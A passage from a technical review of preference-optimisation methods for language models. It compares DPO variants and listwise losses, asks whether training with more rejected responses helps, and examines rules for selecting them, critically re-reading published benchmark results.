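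The experiment used one rejected response for each preferred one, so it compares losses but doesn't test whether using more rejected responses helps. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the falling likelihood explains DPO's poor results, but they don't run a test that varies it alone. The comparison with NCA can't isolate this cause, because NCA also changes the weights on both responses throughout training.

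### Anchors from the model itself

D2O, or distributional dispreference optimisation, is for data that has rejected responses but no trustworthy preferred ones. Duan, Yi and colleagues introduced it in *Negating Negatives* (2024), mainly to reduce harmful output. The model generates several responses of its own to each prompt, and these serve as anchors on the preferred side of the comparison. Leaving aside the separate strengths and reference models that the method allows for the two sides, the loss with M anchors $a_1,\dots,a_M$ is

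$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat r(x,a_m)-\hat r(x,y_l)\Big)$$

The method puts many responses on the preferred side and one on the rejected side, the reverse of S-DPO. The variety of rejected responses comes from the dataset as a whole. Duan and colleagues therefore interpret the method as learning to avoid a distribution of rejected responses, depending less on any single comparison.

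The loss still contains only a difference, but the anchors make it harder for all the rewards to fall together. By the same formula that explained the harmless fall, if the anchors are samples from the reference model, their average implicit reward approaches $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ as M grows. That average is zero when the model hasn't changed and negative when it has. Moving probability away from the model's usual responses therefore raises the loss, and the easiest way to lower the loss is to suppress the rejected response and leave most others unchanged. A few anchors constrain the model less, because it can make those particular responses more likely while similar ones become less likely.

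Anchors also preserve the model's usual faults. If one in five of its answers about mould cites an invented trial, about one anchor in five will too, and the loss will raise the probability of those answers along with the good ones. D2O can suppress that fault only if the dataset's rejected responses include enough fabrications to outweigh the anchors that contain them.

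## Do more rejected responses beat a single pair?

To find out whether extra rejected responses help, a developer can keep the prompts, the preferred responses and the loss fixed and change only N. Chen and colleagues ran the fullest early test of this in the paper that introduced InfoNCA and NCA. They took the fine-tuned Mistral-7B model from which Zephyr was made and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. They always kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt and varied how many of the other three they included. The table gives MT-Bench scores multiplied by ten, and scores on AlpacaEval, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's.

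| Responses per prompt (K) | MT-Bench, InfoNCA | MT-Bench, NCA | AlpacaEval, InfoNCA | AlpacaEval, NCA | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The average rises by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but one of the four scores dips at K = 3 and another is unchanged from K = 3 to K = 4. On MT-Bench, a single pair also gave about four-fifths of the gain from three rejected responses. The model scored 6.45 out of 10 before preference training, 7.38 after InfoNCA with one rejected response, and 7.63 with three.

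The longest series of tests comes from recommendation. In the S-DPO experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 rejected titles per prompt on LastFM, a dataset of music listening. The models named the right artist more and more often as the number grew. But the rejected titles were drawn at random, and nothing is wrong with them as text. Each shows only something that a particular user didn't choose. A model may well need many such examples to learn a user's taste, so the result doesn't show that it needs many faulty answers to learn what a fault is.

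Tests with sampled responses also favour larger sets, but in these tests the preferred response can change as the set grows. *Multi-Preference Optimization* reports steady gains on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the benchmark, when the number of responses per prompt rises from two to eight. Liu and colleagues varied the length of their ranked lists of Reddit summaries and found that most losses did better with more than two responses, although only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. The best of eight samples is usually better than the best of two. If quality is normally distributed, the best of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight averages 1.42. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better preferred responses. The tests on UltraFeedback and LastFM avoid this problem because the preferred response stays the same.

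### The same responses under different losses

A developer who has four responses per prompt can also use all of them with the ordinary DPO loss. In the NCA experiments, Chen and colleagues paired the best response with each of the other three, and also tried all six possible pairs. People then compared these models' answers to the MT-Bench prompts with those of the DPO model trained on single pairs.

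| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against single-pair DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA, four responses | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO on several pairs underperforms InfoNCA and NCA. It did on MT-Bench, but people slightly preferred the responses from plain DPO on three pairs to those from InfoNCA, and on AlpacaEval DPO on three pairs beat NCA.

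The human results are also too close to rank the better methods. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, and the four percentages match 93 wins out of 160 for three plain pairs, 77 for all six pairs, 91 for InfoNCA and 95 for NCA. If the judgements were counted this way, the top three methods are within four wins of each other, while the standard error for 160 independent comparisons is about four percentage points, or six wins. These three methods probably beat the single pair, though InfoNCA's result is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result for all six pairs is indistinguishable from an even split, so it doesn't support the claim that using all the pairs does harm.

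The MT-Bench averages also rest on few answers. If two answers dropped from 10 to 1, the average would fall by 0.11, nearly the whole difference between one pair and three. IPO, another loss function for single pairs, scored 7.45, above both versions of DPO with extra pairs and close to NCA.

At its default temperature, InfoNCA is almost the same as the one-versus-many softmax loss, so comparing it with training on three pairs is close to testing the joint loss against separate comparisons on the same data. Which method does better depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's advantage to a guarantee that it reaches the ideal model, a guarantee the DPO variants lack, but the experiment doesn't meet the conditions for it.

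### A contrary result on UltraFeedback

*Multi-Preference Optimization* repeats several of these comparisons on UltraFeedback's original responses, with a newly fine-tuned Mistral-7B and with Llama-3-8B. Its results support the opposite conclusion. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers, and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions.

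| Loss | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| One-versus-many softmax | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO, unweighted | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| MPO, weighted | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

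With the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and MT-Bench included, each loss had eight comparisons with single-pair DPO. The one-versus-many loss did worse in six, and InfoNCA and all-pairs DPO each did worse in seven. Using three rejected responses instead of one therefore gave no overall improvement under any of these losses, and the results were usually somewhat worse.

In both papers, InfoNCA beats single-pair DPO on MT-Bench for Mistral, by 7.63 to 7.34 in the NCA experiments and by 7.0 to 6.7 in *Multi-Preference Optimization*. The disagreement comes from the other benchmarks. The NCA experiments used the original AlpacaEval, on which all the trained models scored between about 90 and 92 per cent, so there was little room to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues also trained differently, updating only small matrices added to the model, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the general setting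 for Mistral in *Multi-Preference Optimization* was 3 × 10⁻⁷.

MPO scores higher than the one-versus-many loss using the same four responses, so the amount of data can't explain the gap. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat good runners-up. The one-versus-many loss puts every response except the best in the rejected group, while MPO puts any response with an above-average score in the preferred group. In UltraFeedback, the second-best of four answers is often quite good, and lowering its probability may also suppress features it shares with the best answer. If this explains the gap, extra responses helped only when decent answers were no longer in the rejected group. The experiment doesn't prove this, because MPO also changes how the update is divided among the preferred responses.

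### Losses on longer ranked lists

Liu and colleagues give the most controlled comparison between pairwise and listwise losses. Their lists of eight responses came from a fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters. Every loss used the same lists, and the pairwise losses used every pair in them. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding to prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The first two columns below show how often Google's PaLM 2 judged each trained model's response better than the dataset's own. The last two show how often human raters chose each of three trained models' outputs, and these percentages don't add up to 100 because of ties.

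| Loss | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, PaLM 2 | Summaries, human choice | Dialogue, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on normalised labels | 58.6 | 28.9 | – | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 19 | 20 |
| Full-ranking Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 | 16 | 20 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 40 | 27 |

Modeling the whole ranking jointly did not help by itself, since the full-ranking loss tied with DPO on summaries and did slightly worse on dialogue. LiPO-λ did better, although its loss is a weighted sum of pairwise DPO losses. When Liu and colleagues replaced its weights with constants, the results got worse. The improvement therefore seems to come from weighting each pair according to the scores and the current ranking.

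LiPO-λ's lead on dialogue shrank from 3.1 to 1.0 percentage points with a larger model of 11 billion parameters. On summaries, its lead was 1.2 points with the small model and 1.4 with the large one. Human raters saw a bigger difference on summaries, choosing LiPO-λ twice as often as either alternative. But the average quality ratings were close, at 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ, 3.67 for the full-ranking loss and 3.63 for DPO.

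Liu and colleagues also ran a test with OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which people ranked the responses. They trained on 2,600 prompts with three responses each. LiPO-λ beat the dataset's best response 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 per cent for DPO and 23.5 per cent for the full-ranking loss. The validation set has only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is about two and a half wins.

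The poor softmax result isn't evidence against S-DPO, because the softmax loss tested here has much softer targets. Each label is a response's average chance of beating the eight responses in the list, counting the comparison with itself as a tie. The labels add up to 4, and a response that beats all the others gets 0.94. Dividing by 4, so that the targets sum to 1, gives that response a target of 0.23, which is less than twice the equal share of 0.125 that each response has at the start of training. S-DPO's one-versus-many loss gives the best response a target of 1.

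### When nearly identical losses give different results

Xie and colleagues compared ways of combining responses in MPPO, whose reward is the average probability of a response's tokens. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with the same reward each time.

| Combination | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best response against one other | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best against three, separate losses | 5.84 | 5.1 |
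| Best against three, merged loss | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| All six pairs, separate losses | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| All six pairs, merged loss | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| Full ranking | 5.87 | 5.4 |

The model scored 3.3 on Arena-Hard before preference training. Training with three rejected responses either slightly beats training with one or loses almost all of its gain over that score, depending on how the three are combined. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rejected responses should be used together in a single loss.

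The gradients make this explanation doubtful. Let $d_i$ be the preferred response's average token probability minus that of rejected response $i$. The two updates for three rejected responses are

$$\text{separate: }\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sigma(-d_i)\,\nabla d_i,\qquad\text{merged: }\sigma\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{3}d_j\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{3}\nabla d_i$$

If all three differences are 0.1, the separate losses multiply each gradient by 0.475 and the merged loss multiplies each by 0.426. The two updates point in the same direction and differ in size by about a tenth. The average difference in the experiment was also roughly 0.1, judging by the loss. The separate losses would add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08, for a model that didn't distinguish between the responses, and training only brought the total down to about 1.94.

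Such similar updates shouldn't lead to a fourfold difference on Arena-Hard. Small discrepancies can accumulate over thousands of steps, but an unlucky run or a poor learning rate is at least as likely to explain the gap. Xie and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and report one score for each loss. Their other conclusion, that it is enough to compare the best response with the rest, has a similar weakness. It holds for the merged losses, where comparing only the best response with the rest scores 21.6 and comparing all pairs scores 7.8, but with separate losses the first method scores 5.1 and the second 14.6.

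### Separate pairs in recommendation

The S-DPO experiments include the comparison that would be most useful for chat models. Chen and colleagues trained with one rejected title, with three rejected titles as separate DPO pairs, and with three together in the softmax loss. The scores are the percentage of cases where the model's first choice was correct.

| Dataset | DPO, one rejected title | DPO, three separate pairs | S-DPO, three rejected titles |
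|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| MovieLens (films) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 52.6 |
| Goodreads (books) | 63.8 | 66.3 | 66.6 |

On Goodreads, nearly all the improvement came from the extra titles. On MovieLens, nearly all of it came from the joint softmax loss, and on LastFM the two contributed about equally. The MovieLens percentages fit a test set of 95 cases, which would make S-DPO's lead three cases. More rejected titles helped to some extent on each dataset, but the case for the softmax loss over separate pairs is weak even in the field its developers designed it for.

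### Length, tuning and training time

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and some of the largest reported gains shrink when the score corrects for length. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO) reports its biggest lead over DPO for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its own responses. With the length correction, that lead in AlpacaEval 2 win rate falls from 12.7 percentage points to 8.7. For Mistral, it falls from 4.5 points to 1.4, which is about the size of the reported standard error. The MT-Bench scores in the other experiments are not corrected for length.

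A more basic flaw in that comparison is that *Multi-Preference Optimization* takes its DPO scores for this setting from the SimPO paper instead of training a DPO model on the same samples. The MPO model trained on two good and two bad responses that a particular reward model picked from five. Differences in the samples or the reward model, rather than in the loss, could therefore account for part of the lead. The comparison on UltraFeedback's original responses is better evidence, and there unweighted MPO leads DPO by only 1.5 to 1.8 points on the length-controlled measure.

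A similar doubt applies to the single-pair baseline in the NCA experiments. It is listed under the name of Zephyr's released model and has the same MT-Bench score, 7.34, which suggests that Chen and colleagues tested that model instead of training one with their own settings. InfoNCA at K = 2 is a fairer baseline because, with one clear winner and a very low temperature, it is practically DPO. It scored 7.38, which reduces the gain from two more responses from 0.29 to 0.25.

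Extra responses also make each training step require more computation. With three rejected responses, the model processes four responses per prompt instead of two. *Multi-Preference Optimization* compares MPO and DPO after equal amounts of training time on Mistral and finds MPO ahead at every checkpoint. No such test was run for the one-versus-many loss, which did worse than DPO on most measures even with its extra computation.

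How much the model is updated can differ too. If a prompt's three pairs enter the dataset as separate examples, one pass over the data takes three times as many steps, and the model sees each preferred response three times. Longer training could then explain a gain, or overfitting a loss. There is some evidence against this explanation for InfoNCA, which scored higher than DPO but ended training with a lower KL divergence from the starting model (0.47, compared with 0.53 for DPO).

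Tuning matters at least as much as the number of responses. Chen and colleagues removed the reference model's probability from InfoNCA's reward and changed nothing else. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65, which is lower than before preference training. The drop is more than ten times the effect of adding two responses. They also tested a grid of temperatures and values of β, and report that larger sets of responses helped across various settings. This is better support than one run at one setting, but it doesn't show how much results vary between runs with the same settings.

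The other experiments don't settle this either. Liu and colleagues calculate 95 per cent confidence intervals by resampling the evaluation results, so the intervals don't account for differences between training runs. They also use the same reward model to label the responses, select the best checkpoint and calculate one of the two automatic scores. The judgements from PaLM 2 and the human raters are more reliable because they are more independent of that model. *Multi-Preference Optimization* averages results over three sets of sampled answers for each decoding setting, but this doesn't measure variation between training runs.

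### Does the preferred response matter more?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) raises a different objection, that the quality of the preferred response matters most. If so, a developer should look for a better preferred response before collecting more rejected ones.

A simple model of the data shows why this is plausible. Suppose that each preferred response is a random draw from a distribution $p_w$ and each rejected response is an independent draw from another distribution, $p_l$. If someone shuffles one preferred and N rejected responses, the probability that a given response is the preferred one is its ratio $p_w/p_l$ divided by the sum of the ratios for the whole set, by the same argument as for InfoNCA. The one-versus-many loss is lowest when the model's shares equal these probabilities. This happens when every implicit reward is the logarithm of $p_w/p_l$, up to a shared constant,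 so the trained model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The solution does not depend on N, so with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training with 15 rejected responses leads to the same model as training with one. Training on separate DPO pairs also leads to this model, because each pair has the same solution. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, their probabilities cancel those of the reference model, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. Its quality can then be no higher than theirs. A smaller β moves the model further towards responses that are more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. At β = 0.1, training makes a response that is twice as common among the preferred responses about 1,000 times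 more likely than before, relative to one that is equally common in both.

The rejected responses still affect this formula because they determine the denominator. If a fault sometimes appears among the rejected responses but never among the preferred ones, its ratio is zero and the ideal model stops producing it. If the fault appears in neither, the data provides no information about it. In the limit, the result therefore depends on which faults occur among the rejected responses at all, and those faults could be spread over different prompts.

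Real training has a finite dataset, so extra rejected responses can still help by giving a better estimate of this solution. The NCA experiments address the objection most directly. Chen and colleagues, who criticise the assumption that the best response in the dataset sets the upper limit of performance, kept that response fixed and added worse ones. The average score rose by 1.6 points on a scale of 100, but a gain this small is compatible with the view that the preferred response matters more. Comparing the two effects would require varying the quality of the preferred responses in the same set-up, which this test doesn't do.

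The simple model also leaves out how the preferred response is chosen. It is usually the best of the responses collected, so a developer who samples more gets a better preferred response as well as more rejected ones. Much of the benefit could remain if the developer then trained on a single pair.

### More prompts or more responses?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more responses to the same prompts and responses to new prompts. The same kind of simple model gives a rough answer. At the first training step, all the implicit rewards are zero, and the update from one prompt is proportional to the preferred response's gradient minus the average gradient of the rejected ones. Suppose that each response's gradient varies around its mean with variance $v$, independently of the others. The variance of the update from one prompt is then

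$$v\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

The variance is 2v with one rejected response, 1.33v with three and 1.07v with 15. Additional rejected responses can at most halve the variance, because the noise from the single preferred response remains.

With a total of R responses, there are R/(N + 1) prompts, and averaging over them gives a variance of

$$\frac{v\,(N+1)^2}{N\,R}$$

This is 4v/R for pairs, 5.3v/R for three rejected responses and 17v/R for 15, so single pairs on many prompts are best if only responses count toward the budget. If a new prompt uses as much of the budget as $c$ additional responses, the best number of rejected responses is $\sqrt{1+c}$. A prompt would have to use as much as eight additional responses to justify three rejected ones.

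Differences between prompts and any similarity between the responses to one prompt both favor collecting more prompts. However, a larger sample of responses may contain a better preferred response, which favors collecting more responses per prompt. The calculation doesn't apply to a dataset like UltraFeedback, which already has four responses per prompt, so using all of them only takes more training time.

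The available experiment appears to contradict this estimate. *Multi-Preference Optimization* reports that on Mistral, MPO trained on 25 per cent of the data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on 50 per cent. MPO uses four responses per prompt and DPO uses two, so both models trained on about the same number of responses. The paper concludes that several responses per prompt help more than additional prompts.

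But the two models also had different losses, and MPO had several preferred responses where DPO had one. MPO also beats DPO with the full set of prompts, so its advantage at a quarter of the data may come from the loss and the additional preferred responses. The comparison also doesn't show how much a given method gains from new prompts. If DPO had already learned most of what it could from the first quarter of UltraFeedback, doubling the number of prompts would help little, and MPO could win without using its responses more efficiently. A direct test would train both models with the same loss and the same total number of responses, one with four responses on each of 16,000 prompts and the other with two on each of 32,000.

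## Which rejected responses should go into the set?

Sampling from a model takes little compute, so a developer can easily collect more responses to a prompt than a loss can use. A common method is to score all the samples with a reward model, then use the highest-scored one as the preferred response and the lowest-scored one as the rejected response. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this method stops working when the pool of samples gets large.

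### The trouble with the worst sample

The experiments used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in two versions: a base model fine-tuned on chat data for the study, and the developer's instruction-tuned release. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts and was then trained with DPO on the best and worst of its samples. As the number of samples per prompt grew from five to 200, AlpacaEval 2 scores fluctuated or fell for every model except the instruction-tuned Mistral, whose score rose at first and later declined.

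The best of 200 samples should be better than the best of five, so the rejected response is more likely to be the problem. To test this, Xiao and colleagues chose seven samples per prompt by score: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained every model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates for the pairings that used the highest-scored sample as the preferred response.

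| Rejected response | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. Training on it beat training on the lowest sample for every model, by 0.7 to 5.0 points. They call this position crucial, but that is too strong for some models. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the second, third and fourth rows differ by 0.4 points, or about three of the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. The safer reading is that both extremes are bad, and that a rejected response nearly as good as the preferred one does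 far more harm than the lowest sample.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 200 averages 2.75, so rejecting the lowest sample from a larger pool gives a more unusual rejected response. Xiao and colleagues used the best sample as the preferred response and found that training loss fell furthest when the lowest sample was the rejected one, but those models scored worse after training. They suspect overfitting. The model may need only a crude feature to tell an obviously broken response from the best one, in which case it learns little about the mistakes it usually makes.

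For practical use, they take the lowest-scored of five random samples as the rejected response and choose the preferred response from the whole pool. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed scores it is closer to one. With this rule, all four models generally improved as the pool grew to 200.

The improvement is small given how many samples it requires. With 400 samples per prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1, compared with 42.0 when it was trained on the best and worst of the 400. But Xiao and colleagues also quote a published score of 48.2 for ordinary DPO with only five samples.

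### Three ways to choose a set

These experiments use a single rejected response per prompt. A developer who uses several also has to decide how much they should differ from one another. Gupta and colleagues compare three rules for this in AMPO, presented at ICML 2025.

All three start the same way. The model being trained samples a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. An encoder also turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The highest-scored response becomes the preferred one, and a rule picks k rejected responses from the rest.

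The simplest rule is to choose the k responses with the lowest scores, breaking ties in favor of the response least similar to those already chosen. But the worst responses may all be versions of the same mistake. Gupta and colleagues plotted the responses' embeddings in two dimensions and saw that the lowest-scored ones tended to lie close together.

The second rule sorts the responses into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k averages, and takes the lowest-scored response from each cluster. The resulting set covers different meanings, but the rule rejects a response from every cluster, even one that contains only good answers.

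Opt-Select, the third rule, chooses the set S that minimises

$$\mathrm{Cost}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S}d_{ij}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, between 0 and 1, $\bar r$ is the average score, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of responses $i$ and $j$. Each response in the pool contributes its distance from the nearest chosen response, multiplied by a weight that is larger for lower scores. The total is therefore low if every low-scoring response is close to at least one chosen response.

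### Six answers on a line

Suppose a model has given six answers to the question about mould in bathroom grout, and their embeddings lie on a line. The developer wants two rejected responses.

| Answer | Position | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Invented trial | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Advice to keep the grout wet | 2 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Vinegar advice, reworded | 4 | 0.2 | 1.24 |
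| Vinegar advice | 5 | 0.1 | 1.37 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0.4 | 1.02 |

The two versions of the vinegar advice have the lowest scores. The cluster rule puts the refusal in one cluster and all the other answers in a second, so it rejects the refusal and the original vinegar advice. Opt-Select rejects the original vinegar advice and the invented trial. The good answer, the advice to keep the grout wet and the reworded vinegar advice are then each one unit from a rejected response, and the refusal is five units away. The weighted sum of these distances is 0.62 + 1.12 + 1.24 + 5 × 1.02 = 8.07. The sum is 11.03 for the cluster rule's set and 12.30 for the two lowest-scoring responses.

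Opt-Select rejects the invented trial, despite its second-highest score, for two reasons. First, the weights differ little between good and bad answers. With scores between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be at most 2.7 times the smallest, so distance often determines the choice. Second, the sum includes a term for the good answer, so rejecting a response close to that answer reduces the sum. Without that term, the best set would be the refusal and the reworded vinegar advice, with a sum of 6.12.

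An exact search takes too long for large pools, so Gupta and colleagues also give a faster, approximate search. It starts with a random set and swaps one response at a time as long as the cost falls. They prove that the final cost is at most five times the minimum. In this example, a search that started with the refusal and the reworded vinegar advice would stop immediately at a cost of 8.58, because no single swap lowers it.

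After selection, the responses go into a one-versus-many softmax loss without a reference model. In the preprint's formula, each response's log-probability is added to a multiple of the difference between its score and the set's average. The plus sign is an error because it weakens the push on the worst rejected responses. The same error appears in an appendix of *Multi-Preference Optimization*.

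Using raw log-probabilities would be a bigger problem. The log-probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by 20, and the softmax would then push about 500 million times as hard on the more probable one, so careful selection would hardly matter. Dividing by length, as SimPO does, largely avoids this, and the settings that Gupta and colleagues recommend (a β of 5 to 10) suggest that their experiments also divided by length.

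### What the AMPO results support

Gupta and colleagues sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the model with each rule. Their baseline was SimPO on the best and worst responses.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| Best against worst (SimPO) | 47.6 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| AMPO, lowest k | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
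| AMPO, clusters | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| AMPO, Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

The baseline differs from the other methods in both its loss and its number of rejected responses, so either or both could explain its lower scores. It may also be a weak baseline. Xiao and colleagues quote a SimPO score of 53.7 on the length-controlled measure for the same starting model, with five samples per prompt and a different reward model. That is higher than any of the AMPO results, although AMPO with clusters scores higher on Arena-Hard, 39.4 to 36.5.

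The comparison among the three AMPO rules is more useful because they share a loss and a value of k. Testing the hypothesis about failure types would require changing only the variety of the rejected responses, and this comparison comes close to that. Choosing by cluster instead of by lowest score gained 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.1 on Arena-Hard and almost nothing on MT-Bench. The standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent on 805 questions is about 1.8 points, so the AlpacaEval 2 difference could be chance. The Arena-Hard difference, about 20 of 500 questions, is the best evidence that variety helped.

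Even there, the scores changed along with the variety. The lowest scores are by definition lower than those the cluster rule picks, and Xiao and colleagues showed that responses with very low scores can work poorly as rejected responses. The difference in scores probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the lowest of 32 normally distributed scores averages 2.07 standard deviations below the mean, about where they recommend taking the rejected response. A control trained on near-duplicates whose scores match those of the cluster rule's set could settle this.

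Gupta and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. AlpacaEval 2 scores tended to fall as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but they changed less for the models trained with clusters or Opt-Select than for those trained on the lowest k or with SimPO. They must have varied the temperature at test time, because a pool sampled at temperature 0 would contain 32 copies of one answer. If the effect is real, it suggests that the more varied sets also improved the answers that a model gives less often.

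None of the main results gives the rate of any particular failure, so they don't measure coverage.

Clusters of meaning also may not match types of failure. In the mould example, the response with the invented trial is close to the good answer because they share most of their text, while the refusal is far from all the other responses. Fabrication, faulty logic and unsafe help all fall into one cluster, and the rule selects only the worst of them. Two clusters might also differ only in topic or layout and contain the same kind of mistake. To cover different types of failure, a developer could have a judge label the fault in each response and then select by label.

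### Does suppressing one response suppress its neighbours?

Opt-Select comes with a theorem that its set maximises the model's expected score. The theorem assumes that once training has reduced a rejected response's probability to zero, any response at distance d from it, except the highest-scored one, can have a probability of at most L × d, for some constant L.

Those assumptions don't support the conclusion. Under the theorem, a set is as good as the best model it permits. Since the preferred response is exempt, every set permits a model that gives that response a probability of 1 and all the others zero. No model could have a higher expected score, so all the sets are equally good by this standard, including the two versions of the vinegar advice.

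The argument works better if it considers the worst model that a set permits. Suppose each of the other responses is as probable as the limit allows, and these probabilities add up to no more than 1. The expected score then falls short of the best response's score, $r_{\mathrm{top}}$, by

$$L\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_{\mathrm{top}}-r_i)\,\min_{j\in S}d_{ij}$$

This sum is similar to Opt-Select's objective, but it weights each response by the gap between its score and the best score. The good answer has a weight of zero, so its distance from the set doesn't affect the sum. For the six mould answers, minimising this sum selects the refusal and the reworded vinegar advice.

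The assumption about neighbours has some support. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one refusal to another, the models refused less often in general, including on new prompts. But this result also counts against exempting the preferred response, since its probability can fall along with those of its neighbours. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is a particular risk if the rule selects a rejected response close to the preferred one, as Opt-Select did in the example.

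Embedding distance also may not reliably predict which responses will change together. An answer that says to add vinegar and one that says never to add it share nearly all their words, so an encoder may place them close together. If nearby responses always changed together, suppressing the dangerous answer would also suppress the safe warning.

The theorem for the cluster rule is narrower. It shows that if the responses within each cluster are close together, rejecting one limits the probability of the others in its cluster. This holds whichever response is rejected, so the theorem gives no reason to choose the one with the lowest score.

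### Choosing by Fisher information

MASS-DPO, a method from 2026, uses Fisher information to choose the rejected responses. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of observations can determine a model's parameters. For the one-versus-many loss, it has a simple form. Let $\phi_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s implicit reward, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this reward fastest, and let $p_i$ be the response's share of the total weight. The information from one prompt is

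$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^{\top},\qquad \bar\phi=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,\phi_i$$

This matrix is the covariance of the gradients. With a single rejected response, it reduces to

$$I=p_w\,p_l\,(\phi_w-\phi_l)(\phi_w-\phi_l)^{\top}$$

A pair of one chosen and one rejected response provides information in only one direction, the difference between the two responses' gradients. Each additional rejected response can add another direction, but a near-duplicate of one already in the set adds almost nothing.

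A standard way to compare such matrices is by their determinants, which measure how much the data determines across all directions combined. Suppose the gradients have two coordinates, all shares are equal, and the preferred response's gradient is (0, 0). Rejected responses with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1/27. If the second gradient is (1, 0.1) instead, close to the first, the determinant is 100 times smaller.

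A real model has billions of parameters, so the matrix for one prompt always has a determinant of zero. A practical method has to reduce the gradients to fewer dimensions, add a small constant to the diagonal or combine information from many prompts.

Fisher information has an advantage over embedding distance because the gradients describe how training would change this particular model. Two responses with different meanings may change the model in nearly the same way. However, the formula doesn't use the responses' scores and gives the same value whichever response is preferred, so an acceptable answer marked as rejected can look as informative as a real mistake. For a pair, the factor $p_w p_l$ is largest when the model gives both responses equal shares. It is 0.25 in that case, compared with 0.09 when the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A model may rate two responses equally because it hasn't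 learned the difference or because they are equally good.

### When a rejected response is acceptable

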